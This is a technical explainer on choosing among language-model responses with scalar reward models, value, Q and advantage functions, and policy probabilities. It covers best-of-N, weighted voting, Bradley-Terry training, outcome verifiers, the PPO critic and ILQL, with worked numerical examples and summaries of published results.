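# Reward models, value functions and policy probabilities as ways to choose among language-model responses

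## What can be used to choose among a model's responses?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce a response, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it draws a special end token. Because the draws are random, one prompt can produce many different responses, some right and some wrong. Developers use this variety by generating several responses, called candidates, and returning only one. The score used to choose among the candidates is called the selector. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use extra computation for techniques of this kind.

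A selector can raise or lower accuracy compared with a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, drew four solutions per problem from small open-weight models. A selector that found the correct solution whenever one existed would have beaten the majority vote by 6 percentage points on GSM8K (school arithmetic), 12 on MATH-500 (competition problems) and 18 on JEEBench (entrance-exam questions). No selector could gain more than this, because it can only return an answer that one of the candidates contains. A selector can also lose accuracy by overturning a correct majority. When a stronger model checked the candidates, accuracy rose above the majority vote by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points on the three benchmarks, but when the original model checked its own candidates under the same prompt,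 accuracy fell below the vote by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points.

*Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (Farinhas, Li and Martins, 2024) derives limits on how much generating more candidates can reduce errors. Suppose each candidate is unacceptable with probability ε, independently of the rest. A perfect selector fails only if all N candidates are unacceptable, which has probability ε^N, while a random selector fails with probability ε however many candidates there are. With ε = 0.3 and N = 4, the two error rates are 0.8% and 30%. Real selectors fall in between, and even one that is somewhat better than random may not bring the error to zero as N grows. One selector in the paper favours better candidates only mildly, and its error never drops much below ε², here 9%. Samples from one model also tend to share mistakes, so the assumption of independence is optimistic.

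Three kinds of score can be used to choose among a model's responses. A scalar reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a complete response and outputs one number for the response's quality. A value function, like the closely related Q-function and advantage, predicts how good a text will be once a given model has finished it. The generating model's own token probabilities also provide a score, without requiring another network. The differences are easier to explain in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards.

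### Generation as a sequence of decisions

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out the standard description. The state is the prompt x plus the tokens written so far. The action is the next token. Nothing uncertain happens after an action: the new state is simply the old text with the token appended. The policy, written π, is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over the next token. The probability of a whole response y of m tokens is then a product:

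π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

A reward function R(x, y) measures the quality of a response y to a prompt x. The reward is usually zero for every action before the end token. If a model writes a ten-line solution to an algebra problem, for example, it receives no reward for the first nine lines, then 1 at the end if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

How much text counts as one action is a matter of convention. In *TDRM* (2025), a paper on step-level rewards, an action is a sentence, but it can also be a block of a fixed number of tokens. *CPGD* (2025) contrasts the token-level view with a response-level view, in which the complete response is a single action and the process stops after one step. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that many methods for training on human preferences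 adopt the response-level view. The response-level view is simpler, but it leaves no unfinished text to judge.

Three quantities follow from these definitions. For a state s and an action a, with reward only at the end:

V(s) = the expected value of R(x, y) if π completes s

Q(s, a) = the expected value of R(x, y) if a comes next and π then continues

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the value function, Q is the Q-function, and A is the advantage, Q − V. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, so V of the bare prompt is 0.40. It starts half of its attempts with a substitution, and 55% of those succeed. It starts the other half with a guess, and 25% of those succeed. The two openings therefore have Q-values of 0.55 and 0.25, and advantages of +0.15 and −0.15. The advantages average to zero because V is always the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy takes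 each action. All these numbers depend on the policy. A stronger model might recover from the guess 90% of the time, and its Q-value for guessing would then be 0.90.

Q and the advantage always rank siblings (alternative continuations of the same partial text) in the same order, because the advantage is Q minus V and V is the same for every sibling.

### From scores to a choice

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-N. The program draws N complete responses independently from the policy, scores each of them and returns the highest-scoring one. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes the basic trade-off, in which a larger N raises the expected reward but takes more compute to generate. This reward is the selector's own score, and whether the real quality of the response also rises depends on the selector.

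Weighted majority voting adds up the same scores across responses that agree. The program draws and scores N responses, groups those with equivalent final answers, and returns the answer whose group has the highest total score. If every response counts as 1, this is plain majority voting, also known as self-consistency. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses estimated probabilities of correctness as the scores and groups answers that are symbolically identical. Both kinds of voting require answers that can match, so they suit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions but not essays.

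Weighting votes by a verifier's scores can help even with only two responses. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) tested this on MATH-500 with a compressed 7-billion-parameter model. A plain vote ties when the two responses disagree, and it reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 71.0% when the model always took its most probable next token. Weighting the votes with a small verifier, a network trained to judge correctness, raised accuracy to 72.7%. With eight responses, the improvement over the baselines grew to 10%. In *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025), weighted voting also consistently beat best-of-N with the same scores on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, when a 1.5-billion-parameter model generated eight or more solutions. A plausible reason is that one inflated score can decide best-of-N, but in a weighted vote it must outweigh the combined scores of other answers.

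*Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that weighted voting can keep returning an inferior answer even when the scores are exact and the number of samples, N, is very large. If one answer deserves a score of 1 and another deserves 0.5, the second wins the vote when the policy produces it more than twice as often as the first, and drawing more samples makes that outcome more certain. Best-of-N with exact scores would choose the better answer as long as it appeared once.

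Best-of-N also differs from weighted voting in that it uses only the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change which response it picks. In a weighted vote, adding 10 to every score makes the weights nearly equal, and the result is close to a plain majority vote. Scalar reward models usually learn from pairs of responses through the Bradley-Terry loss, which fixes only the differences between scores and leaves their zero point arbitrary. Their raw outputs therefore suit best-of-N better than voting, unless someone first converts them to a scale with a meaningful zero.

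### Where reward and value coincide

On finished responses, the distinction between reward and value disappears in theory. For language models the Q-function obeys a simple identity, where rₜ is the reward for the action at step t:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁)

At the last step, the action is the end token and the reward is R(x, y). Nothing follows, so the next state's V is zero and the Q of the last action equals R(x, y). *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) assigns the reward to the finished response instead of the final action, defining the response's value as its reward, but the number is the same. Adding up the advantages along a response cancels all the intermediate values and leaves R(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) is the same for every candidate because they share a prompt. An ideal reward model, an ideal value function and a sum of ideal advantages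 would therefore rank any set of finished responses to that prompt identically, provided all of them refer to the same reward.

In practice, reward models and value functions fall short of this agreement, although their architectures are similar. Both usually use a language model to produce an internal representation and a small output layer, the head, to turn it into a number. A scalar reward model produces one number, at the last token, while a value function produces one at every token. The two differ in what they learn to predict, the data they learn from and the loss used to train them.

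A value function and a reward model can have different targets even when both start from the same reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains a value function called the critic alongside the policy. As Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Don't throw away your value model!*, PPO subtracts a penalty at each token in proportion to how far the policy's log-probability has moved from that of the reference model, from which training started. The critic therefore learns to predict the reward minus future penalties, while the reward model's score doesn't include those penalties.

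Reward models and value functions also differ in their training data and losses. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reward models learn from a fixed set of comparisons, while value functions typically learn by regression on fresh responses from the current policy, so their targets shift as the policy changes. Some models combine features of both. An outcome reward model predicts at every token whether the final answer will be correct, which makes it nearly a value function, but it learns from fixed labels. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Depending on the labels it was trained on, its score indicates either whether the step is valid or the estimated chance of success from there.

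Knowing what a score represents in theory is still useful in practice. A network that scores every step of a solution produces many scores, so we need a way to get a single score for the whole solution. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) compared the mean, minimum and final scores from one such network, PQM, and found that the final score worked best for choosing among solutions. This is expected for a value-type model, because uncertainty about the rest of the text remains until the last position.

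No comparable identity links the policy's probabilities to the reward. π(y | x) measures how typical a response is of the model that wrote it. Typical responses may be good, particularly after training that made rewarded responses more likely, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. One variant, the implicit reward, compares a response's probability under the trained policy with its probability under the reference model, so it measures how training changed the response's probability rather than how typical the response is.

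### Three candidates, three choices

An invented example shows how the scores can part ways. A model has written three complete solutions to a maths problem, and three selectors have scored them:

| Candidate | Description | Reward score | Value | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 1.2 | 0.70 | −48 |
| B | Wrong but polished | 1.9 | 0.55 | −60 |
| C | Wrong, short and common | 0.4 | 0.35 | −20 |

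Best-of-N returns B with the reward model, A with the value function, and C with the log-probability. The reward model may have learned from readers who liked a tidy layout, while the value function learned from whether answers turned out right. The log-probability falls with every token that is not certain, which gives short responses such as C an advantage. C is about 1.4 trillion times as probable as A. The value function picks the right answer here only because of the numbers chosen for this example. Its values are still far from ideal, since a perfect value function would score the finished candidates 1 for A and 0 for B and C.

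Voting can change which answer is chosen. Suppose the model writes eight solutions, of which three reach A's answer, one reaches B's and four reach C's, and each solution has the value listed in the table for its answer. A plain vote chooses C. A value-weighted vote chooses A, because the values sum to 2.10 for A, 0.55 for B and 1.40 for C. If one of A's solutions had reached C's answer instead, the sums would be 1.40 for A and 1.75 for C, and C would win even though the value function still rates A highest.

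The most direct way to compare selectors is by how often the candidate they return is correct. Wrong candidates that score well affect this accuracy most. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) analyse a selector that either accepts or rejects each response. If a fraction p of responses is correct and the selector accepts every correct one plus a fraction α of the wrong ones, the accuracy of best-of-N levels off at p / (p + (1 − p)α) as N grows. With p = 0.2 and α = 0.1, that is 71%. A selector that rejects some correct responses but accepts no wrong ones only requires more samples. Graded scores can be overoptimised, in which case the learned score of the chosen response keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls.

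The scores differ more when they are used on unfinished text. A reward model trained only on complete responses has not learned to judge partial ones, while a value function is trained to do exactly that. Mudgal and colleagues used a value function to choose among several short blocks of text, keeping the block with the highest value and continuing from there. They matched the reward of best-of-N over whole responses with up to ten times fewer candidates at each choice.

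A score is calibrated if, when read as a probability, it matches the actual frequency of success. A score can rank responses well without being calibrated. Candidate A's value of 0.70 is natural to read as a probability of success, but the reward score of 1.9 is not. The −48 is the logarithm of the chance of producing that exact wording, which is weak evidence of whether the response is correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) measured both ranking and calibration for a model answering HotpotQA questions. Across questions, the probability of the answer ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 72% of the time, compared with 66% for a separately trained classifier. But the classifier was better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and actual accuracy of 0.07, compared with 0.36 for the answer probability.

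The computation required depends largely on how much text the model must generate. A reward model reads a finished response in a single pass, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes as taking considerably less computation than writing the response token by token. A value function can also score a finished response in a single pass, but using it to steer the text block by block requires repeated calls during generation. The policy's probabilities require almost no extra computation because the model already calculates them as it writes.

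## How does a scalar reward model rank whole responses?

A scalar reward model usually learns from comparisons. An annotator, either a person or another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The annotator doesn't have to score either response, and both may be poor.

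### Learning from pairs

Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the usual construction. Developers start with a pretrained language model. At each token, the model computes a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers that represents the text up to that point. Developers add a linear head, which multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a learned weight and sums the results to give the reward r(x, y). The head uses the last token because the network reads from left to right, so only the final hidden state can reflect the whole response.

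Training needs a loss that links these scores to the annotator's choices. The standard one comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers y⁺ to

P(y⁺ preferred) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1.1 gives 75%. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

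L = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula.

One training step shows what the loss does. In the invented example of the previous section, the reward model gave 1.2 to A, the correct solution, and 1.9 to B, which was wrong but polished. Suppose an annotator now marks A as the better of the two. To keep the arithmetic short, let the hidden state have only two numbers, the first reflecting sound algebra and the second a tidy layout:

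- The head's weights are (0.2, 0.9).
- A's hidden state is (1.5, 1.0), so its score is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.2.
- B's hidden state is (0.5, 2.0), so its score is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.9.

A's score minus B's is −0.7, so the model gives the annotator's choice, A, a probability of σ(−0.7) = 0.33, and the loss is 1.10. Gradient descent moves the weights along (1 − 0.33) times the difference between A's hidden state and B's, or 0.67 × (1, −1). With a learning rate of 0.5, the new weights are about (0.53, 0.57). A now scores 1.37 and B 1.40, and the loss has fallen to 0.71. A second step on the same pair would put A ahead, 1.49 to 1.02.

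The model now gives more weight to algebra and less to layout. The size of the step depended on how badly the model had ranked the pair. If the annotator had preferred B, the factor would have been 0.33 instead of 0.67. In a real model, the gradient also changes the network beneath the head, and the numbers in a hidden state rarely have such clear meanings. According to Lambert, developers usually make only one pass through the data because more passes lead to overfitting.

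### Learning from right and wrong answers

Where someone can check the answers, training doesn't need pairs. An outcome verifier, also called an outcome reward model, learns from single responses with a label z, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It converts its raw score into a probability p = σ(r) and minimises the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[z ln p + (1 − z) ln(1 − p)]

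The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, while an outcome verifier's loss depends on each score separately. If 1.2 and 1.9 were a verifier's raw scores for A and B, its probabilities of correctness would be 0.77 and 0.87. Its loss would be 0.26 for A, which is correct, and 2.04 for B, which is wrong. Training would raise A's score and lower B's, with gradient magnitudes of 0.23 and 0.87, whereas the Bradley-Terry gradient has magnitude 0.67 for both. Adding 10 to both scores would leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but raise the verifier's loss on B to about 11.9.

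Cross-entropy therefore gives the scores a fixed meaning, but some of what the verifier learns is useless for selection. It can lower its loss by recognising hard problems and predicting failure for every candidate, which shifts all the scores for a given problem together. Training on pairs that share a prompt doesn't reward this. *HSRM* (2026), which trained verifiers on a language model's hidden states, offers some support for this argument. Of the training objectives it compared, a version of the Bradley-Terry loss was the most accurate at choosing one of eight solutions and best separated right from wrong solutions to the same problem.

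Outcome verifiers go back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the GSM8K benchmark. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions, drew 100 solutions for each of about 7,500 training problems and labelled each solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. For each test problem, the verifier scored 100 new solutions and the highest-scoring one was returned. With this verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The verifier helped only when there were enough training problems, because with few of them it overfitted to the correct answers. The labels also counted solutions as correct when they reached the right answer through bad reasoning, a flaw that remains common.

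Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to make a prediction after every token. It ended up more accurate than one that made a single prediction at the end of the solution, although adding dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) brought the single-prediction version to a similar level. They used squared error as the default loss, and using cross-entropy instead made a negligible difference.

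### Scores for unfinished responses

A reward model trained only on complete responses will still score a partial one, but its training doesn't determine what that score should be. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model can minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses while assigning any value to partial ones. In an extreme case, it could score every partial response as 0 and produce the correct reward only at the last token. A program that used this model to steer generation token by token would have no guidance until the response was almost finished.

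In practice, reward models probably apply some of what they learn from full responses to partial ones, but the loss doesn't require it. Rashid and colleagues propose cutting both responses in a pair at the same length, labeling the opening of the preferred response as preferred, and training on these openings. The labels are noisy because a response can begin well and go wrong later. With unlimited data, the difference between two openings' scores would give the probability that the first comes from the preferred response, among pairs like those in the dataset. In their experiments, guiding generation with this reward model worked better than using one trained only on full responses, and about as well as fine-tuning the policy itself.

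*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) uses a different target for partial responses, the score of the best possible completion. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses and a second loss that moves each partial response's score toward the highest score reachable by adding one token. This target can be much higher than the average reward the policy would achieve. For example, if an opening leads to a reward of 0.9 once in a hundred attempts and 0.1 otherwise, its best completion scores 0.9, but its expected reward is about 0.11.

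### Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy

Researchers test reward models in two main ways. Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, so it closely matches the training loss. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts for which the best of N responses gets the highest score. The order of the other responses doesn't matter, but the model fails on a prompt if any of them outscores the best one.

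Reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can have very different best-of-N accuracy. For example, a test might have ten prompts, each with one best response and three others, and compare the best response with each of the others, for a total of 30 comparisons. A model that gets 21 of them right has a pairwise accuracy of 70%. If its nine errors fall on three prompts, it finds the best response for the other seven, so its best-of-4 accuracy is also 70%. If the errors fall on nine different prompts, it finds the best response for only one, so its best-of-4 accuracy is 10%.

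*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured pairwise and best-of-N accuracy with more than 3,000 real user prompts and responses from 14 language models. It tested both scalar reward models and language models acting as judges, and accuracy was on average 17.5% lower on the best-of-N task. On harmlessness, the scalar model ArmoRM and the judge Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost the same pairwise accuracy, 66.3% and 66.1%, but their best-of-N accuracies were 49.7% and 29.9%. Some rankings reversed, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet more accurate than Mistral Large on pairs (76.4% to 72.5%) but less accurate on best-of-N (51.8% to 58.3%). The two measures agreed much more closely on helpfulness.

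Best-of-N accuracy generally predicted practical performance better than pairwise accuracy did. Zhou and colleagues had the scalar models choose among five new responses and graded the choices on outside benchmarks. The resulting ranking of the models tended to be closer to their ranking by best-of-N accuracy than to their ranking by pairwise accuracy. But the test's labels came from GPT-4, which agreed with human annotators on only 75% to 78% of a sample of pairs, so small differences between the models' scores mean little.

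The two measures disagreed less on a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), where they ranked the models in almost the same order. *RMGAP* tests whether reward models adapt to what a particular user asks for. For each of 1,097 tasks, Zhou and Li generated four responses in different styles, then wrote a separate prompt to suit each one, such as a request for a precise legal definition or for an explanation to teenagers. The best scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 70.0% pairwise accuracy and 49.2% best-of-4 accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing among four responses. If its errors had been independent, it would have won all three comparisons needed to pick the best response only 34% of the time, so the errors must have clustered on certain prompts.

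Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning. The same 8-billion-parameter model ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings only 58% of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) offers a partial explanation: even a small change of wording creates a text the model probably never saw in training, so its score is an extrapolation.

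### Selectors that compare candidates or write judgments

The standard scalar model reads each response separately, so it never compares two candidates directly. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, keep the scalar head but put the prompt and all the candidates into one input, with a marker between candidates. The head reads the hidden state at the end of each candidate and outputs one score for each. Training raises the best candidate's share of the exponentiated scores:

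L = −ln [e^(r_best) / (e^(r₁) + … + e^(r_N))]

With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The network processes text from left to right, so a candidate's score can depend on earlier candidates but not later ones. The training procedure therefore shuffles their order.

Yang and colleagues compared joint and separate scoring on six benchmarks of responses about images and videos. Joint scoring raised average accuracy from 54.0% to 64.8% with one 4-billion-parameter base model, and from 63.0% to 65.1% with another. With the second model, joint scoring helped on both best-of-4 tests, raising accuracy from 49.6% to 58.8% and from 40.6% to 47.5%, but hurt on all three pairwise image benchmarks. Joint scoring also took up to four times less computation with four candidates, because the network processed the image or video only once.

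Another approach replaces the head with a language model that writes its judgment as text. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two such judges to choose among answers to medical and scientific questions. The judges applied a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each question, and returned the answer with the highest total. A larger model then graded the chosen answers. On average, they scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer when chosen from 4 candidates and 17.2 points higher when chosen from 40. These gains probably depend on the rubrics, which few ordinary prompts have.

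Zhang and colleagues found that having judges rate each criterion from 0 to 10 produced fewer tied totals than having them answer true or false, and that using the ratings as training rewards more often produced the better policy. But with the stronger of the two judges used in training, the ratings agreed with reference labels less often than the true-or-false answers did. A selector can therefore become more useful while its individual verdicts become less accurate, because a tie gives no basis for a choice.

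Few experiments compare written judgments with a scalar head under equal conditions. *PaTaRM* (2025) trained scalar Bradley-Terry models from the same base models and on the same data as its own scorer, which writes an evaluation. Each selector chose from eight responses. On responses from a 4-billion-parameter model, the 8-billion-parameter written scorer improved the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, by 5.33% over its scalar counterpart. The case for abandoning the scalar head is weaker in Zhou and Li's benchmark, where a 235-billion-parameter judge that ranked all four responses at once reached 49.3% best-of-4 accuracy, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter scalar model. The judge's rankings stayed the same after rewording only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the scalar model.

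Reinforcement learning can directly train a model to write judgments. *AgentV-RL* (2026) rewards a verifier with +1 when its verdict on a solution is right and −1 when it is wrong. On MATH-500, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose a correct solution from 128 candidates for 45.2% of problems, compared with 60.6% for a trained verifier of the same size and family.

Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) combined both ideas in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*. Their model reads all the candidates together, reasons in text and ends with the number of its choice. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems that it usually failed to solve. Each training prompt contained 2 to 16 of the model's own solutions, with at least one correct and no more than half correct, and the model earned a reward for choosing a correct one. The table gives its accuracy in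 choosing among eight solutions to competition problems. Some of these solutions came from a larger model whose solutions it had not seen in training.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Test | One solution | Majority vote | Selector before training | Selector after training | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 45.4% | 63.3% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
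| 1.7 billion parameters | AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 52.6% | 38.3% | 54.2% | 60.0% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | HMMT 2025 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.3% | 53.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 76.3% | 83.8% | 78.8% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | AIME 2025 | 69.2% | 76.7% | 72.9% | 78.3% | 86.7% |
| 8 billion parameters | HMMT 2025 | 40.4% | 50.0% | 46.3% | 56.3% | 56.7% |

Before training, the selector was worse than a majority vote in five of the six rows. After training, it was better in all six, but its lead on AIME was at most two points, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem test. The larger gains came on HMMT, where correct answers were more often in the minority. Training on programming problems helped less. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this partly to unreliable labels, since a faulty program can pass a limited set of test cases.

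The experiment did not include a scalar reward model, so it doesn't show which kind of selector would have chosen better. Unlike a scalar head, the trained selector needs all the candidates to fit into one input and outputs a single choice without scores, so it can't supply the weights for a weighted majority vote.

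## How are value, Q and advantage functions learned for text?

The value of an unfinished text is the average outcome of completions that a model has yet to write, so nobody can tell it just by reading the text. Developers could estimate it by generating many completions of each partial response, or prefix, and counting the successes, but a long solution contains thousands of prefixes. Most training methods therefore use a target that takes less computation to produce. The choice of target also determines whether the value describes continuations by the model that wrote the training data, the model in training, or an ideal model that doesn't exist.

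### Labelling every prefix with the outcome

The simplest target is the outcome of a single rollout. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) sampled solutions to maths problems from a language model and labelled each one z = 1 if its final answer was right and z = 0 if wrong. They copied the label to every prefix of the solution. Their outcome-supervised value model (OVM) is the language model with an added linear layer, trained to minimise the squared error (v − z)² between its score v and the label, summed over all prefixes.

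A single label can badly misjudge a prefix, because a sound first step gets a 0 if the model makes a mistake later. Averaging removes this problem. Suppose n of the sampled solutions begin with the same prefix and k of them end correctly. Together they contribute this much to the loss:

k(v − 1)² + (n − k)v²

The derivative is zero at v = k/n, and the cross-entropy loss has the same minimum. If ten solutions share an opening and four succeed, the best score for that opening is 0.4, which estimates the model's chance of succeeding from there. This estimate applies when the model that sampled the solutions also finishes the text. Long prefixes rarely occur twice, so the network has to combine evidence from similar ones.

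Cobbe and colleagues had already trained a verifier with labels of this kind. Yu, Gao and Wang showed that its scores on partial solutions are values and used them to guide a beam search. At each step, the search extends several partial solutions into K candidates and keeps those with the highest values. With Llama 2 7B and K = 20, it solved 69.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 65.5% when an outcome reward model chose among 20 finished solutions. On Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the figures were 78.7% and 65.3%. With K = 100, the gaps narrowed to about two points on GSM8K and three on Game of 24.

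A high value doesn't mean that every step so far is valid. A valid step can also have a low value, as when a correct sum in Game of 24 leaves numbers that can't make 24. Yu, Gao and Wang found that labels for whether a step was valid matched labels for whether it was both valid and useful 98.6% of the time on GSM8K, but only 56.9% of the time on Game of 24. A process reward model trained on validity guided the search as well as OVM on GSM8K but failed on Game of 24.

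The models in these experiments are old, but two of the 2025 methods described below also use the outcomes of whole rollouts as training targets.

### The critic in PPO

PPO trains its critic on rollouts too, but with a different reward. Liu and colleagues give the reward for the token at step t as

rₜ = −β ln [π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)], plus R(x, y) if this is the last token

Here π_ref is the reference model and β scales the penalty. Without the optional discount for later rewards, the return Gₜ is the sum of the rewards from step t to the end. The critic minimises the squared error (V(sₜ) − Gₜ)².

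Suppose a response has four tokens left and will earn a final reward of 1. If β is 0.1 and the policy's log-probability for each of these tokens is 0.5 above the reference model's, each token incurs a penalty of 0.05. The return is 0.80 with four tokens left and 0.95 with one left. The critic's target is therefore the final reward minus the remaining penalties, not a probability of success, even when the final reward is always 0 or 1. The target also depends on how the current policy would finish the text, and this policy changes with every update.

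In practice, PPO often mixes the observed rewards with the critic's own predictions, using a method called generalised advantage estimation. It first computes the one-step error δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), then estimates the advantage as

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The critic's target is this sum plus V(sₜ). With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and the target is the full return. A smaller λ reduces noise but makes the target depend more on the critic's predictions. A common setting is 0.95, which gives the final reward a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, at a position 100 tokens earlier. At 1,000 tokens earlier, the weight is effectively zero.

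Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, identified this decay as one of two reasons why PPO failed on long chains of reasoning. The other was the common practice of initialising the critic from a reward model. Their reward model gave lower scores to earlier, less complete prefixes. V therefore rose along the response regardless of its content, which made most one-step errors positive. Early tokens accumulated more of these errors, so their advantages were too high. The policy learned to favour early tokens, its responses became shorter and its accuracy fell.

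Yuan and colleagues trained the critic on full returns from a fixed policy, the same target OVM uses, before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, they used λ = 1 for the critic and kept λ = 0.95 for the policy, where lower noise speeds up learning. Together, these two changes raised PPO's AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0.

Some developers had dropped the critic because of PPO's problems. GRPO, for example, compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The repairs to the critic gave developers a reason to keep it. *VAPO* (2025) adopted both changes, and *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) describes another, which sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(αl), where l is the response's length and α is a constant, so that longer responses get a λ closer to 1. According to the same paper, VAPO outperformed DAPO, which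 has no critic. Developers usually discard the critic after training, although Liu and colleagues kept it to guide a tree search.

### Learning Q by Bellman backup

A Bellman backup replaces the final outcome with the network's own estimate one token later. The target for Q(sₜ, aₜ) is rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁), where V is the estimate from the network being trained. Repeated updates carry information from the end of a response back to its beginning. This allows a network to learn from text that other people or models wrote, and to estimate the value of continuations that are better than the average one in the data. However, an error in one estimate becomes part of the target for another.

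Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, applied this idea to a fixed dataset of text with rewards. Their method, ILQL, trains Q with the squared error against rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁). It trains V with an asymmetric squared error, called an expectile loss:

|τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V is the average of the Q-values in the data. With τ = 0.9, the loss weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so V moves towards the Q-value of the best action. For example, if two equally common tokens have Q-values of 0 and 1, V is 0.5 with τ = 0.5 and 0.9 with τ = 0.9. V therefore estimates the result of finishing the text with an improved policy that mostly chooses the better continuations found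 in the data.

The network may mistakenly assign high Q-values to tokens that never follow a given prefix in the data. To counter this, ILQL adds a small cross-entropy loss that raises the Q-value of the token in the data relative to all the others. To generate text, it adds β(Q − V) to each token's log-probability under a model fine-tuned on the same data, where β sets how strongly Q − V influences the choice of token.

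Snell and colleagues illustrate the benefit with film reviews. Suppose reviews that begin "The movie was" are usually positive and those that begin "The movie wasn't" are usually negative, but the most positive reviews also begin with "The movie wasn't". A value function trained on average outcomes rates "was" higher, while ILQL can rate "wasn't" higher because it estimates the outcome when good choices follow.

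The advantage over average-outcome values was smaller in a realistic task. GPT-2 small, a very small model by current standards, asked questions to identify an image and lost one point for each turn on which the image was not yet identified. ILQL scored −5.21, slightly worse than the average-outcome method's −5.14. When a new reward penalised questions that led to yes-or-no answers, which were common in the data, ILQL scored −5.57 and the average-outcome method −5.91. When the penalty also covered other uninformative answers, the scores were −6.57 and −7.63. ILQL, which learns to expect better behaviour than the data contains, helped most when the data was poorly suited to the reward.

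Yu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *B-Coder*, used Bellman backups to train a program-writing model. Ordinary Q-learning became steadily worse, even on the training problems. They therefore used a more cautious target:

r + γQ(s′, â), where â is the most probable next token under the original pretrained model

s′ is the text once the current token has been added, and γ = 0.999 slightly discounts later rewards. The value is calculated as if the pretrained model will finish the program by always taking its most probable token. Yu, Tao and colleagues also used that model's token scores as the starting point for Q, so training began with a sensible ranking of tokens.

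B-Coder ranks finished programs by reversing the backup. If Q(s, a) is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows, subtracting that later value recovers the reward:

r̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

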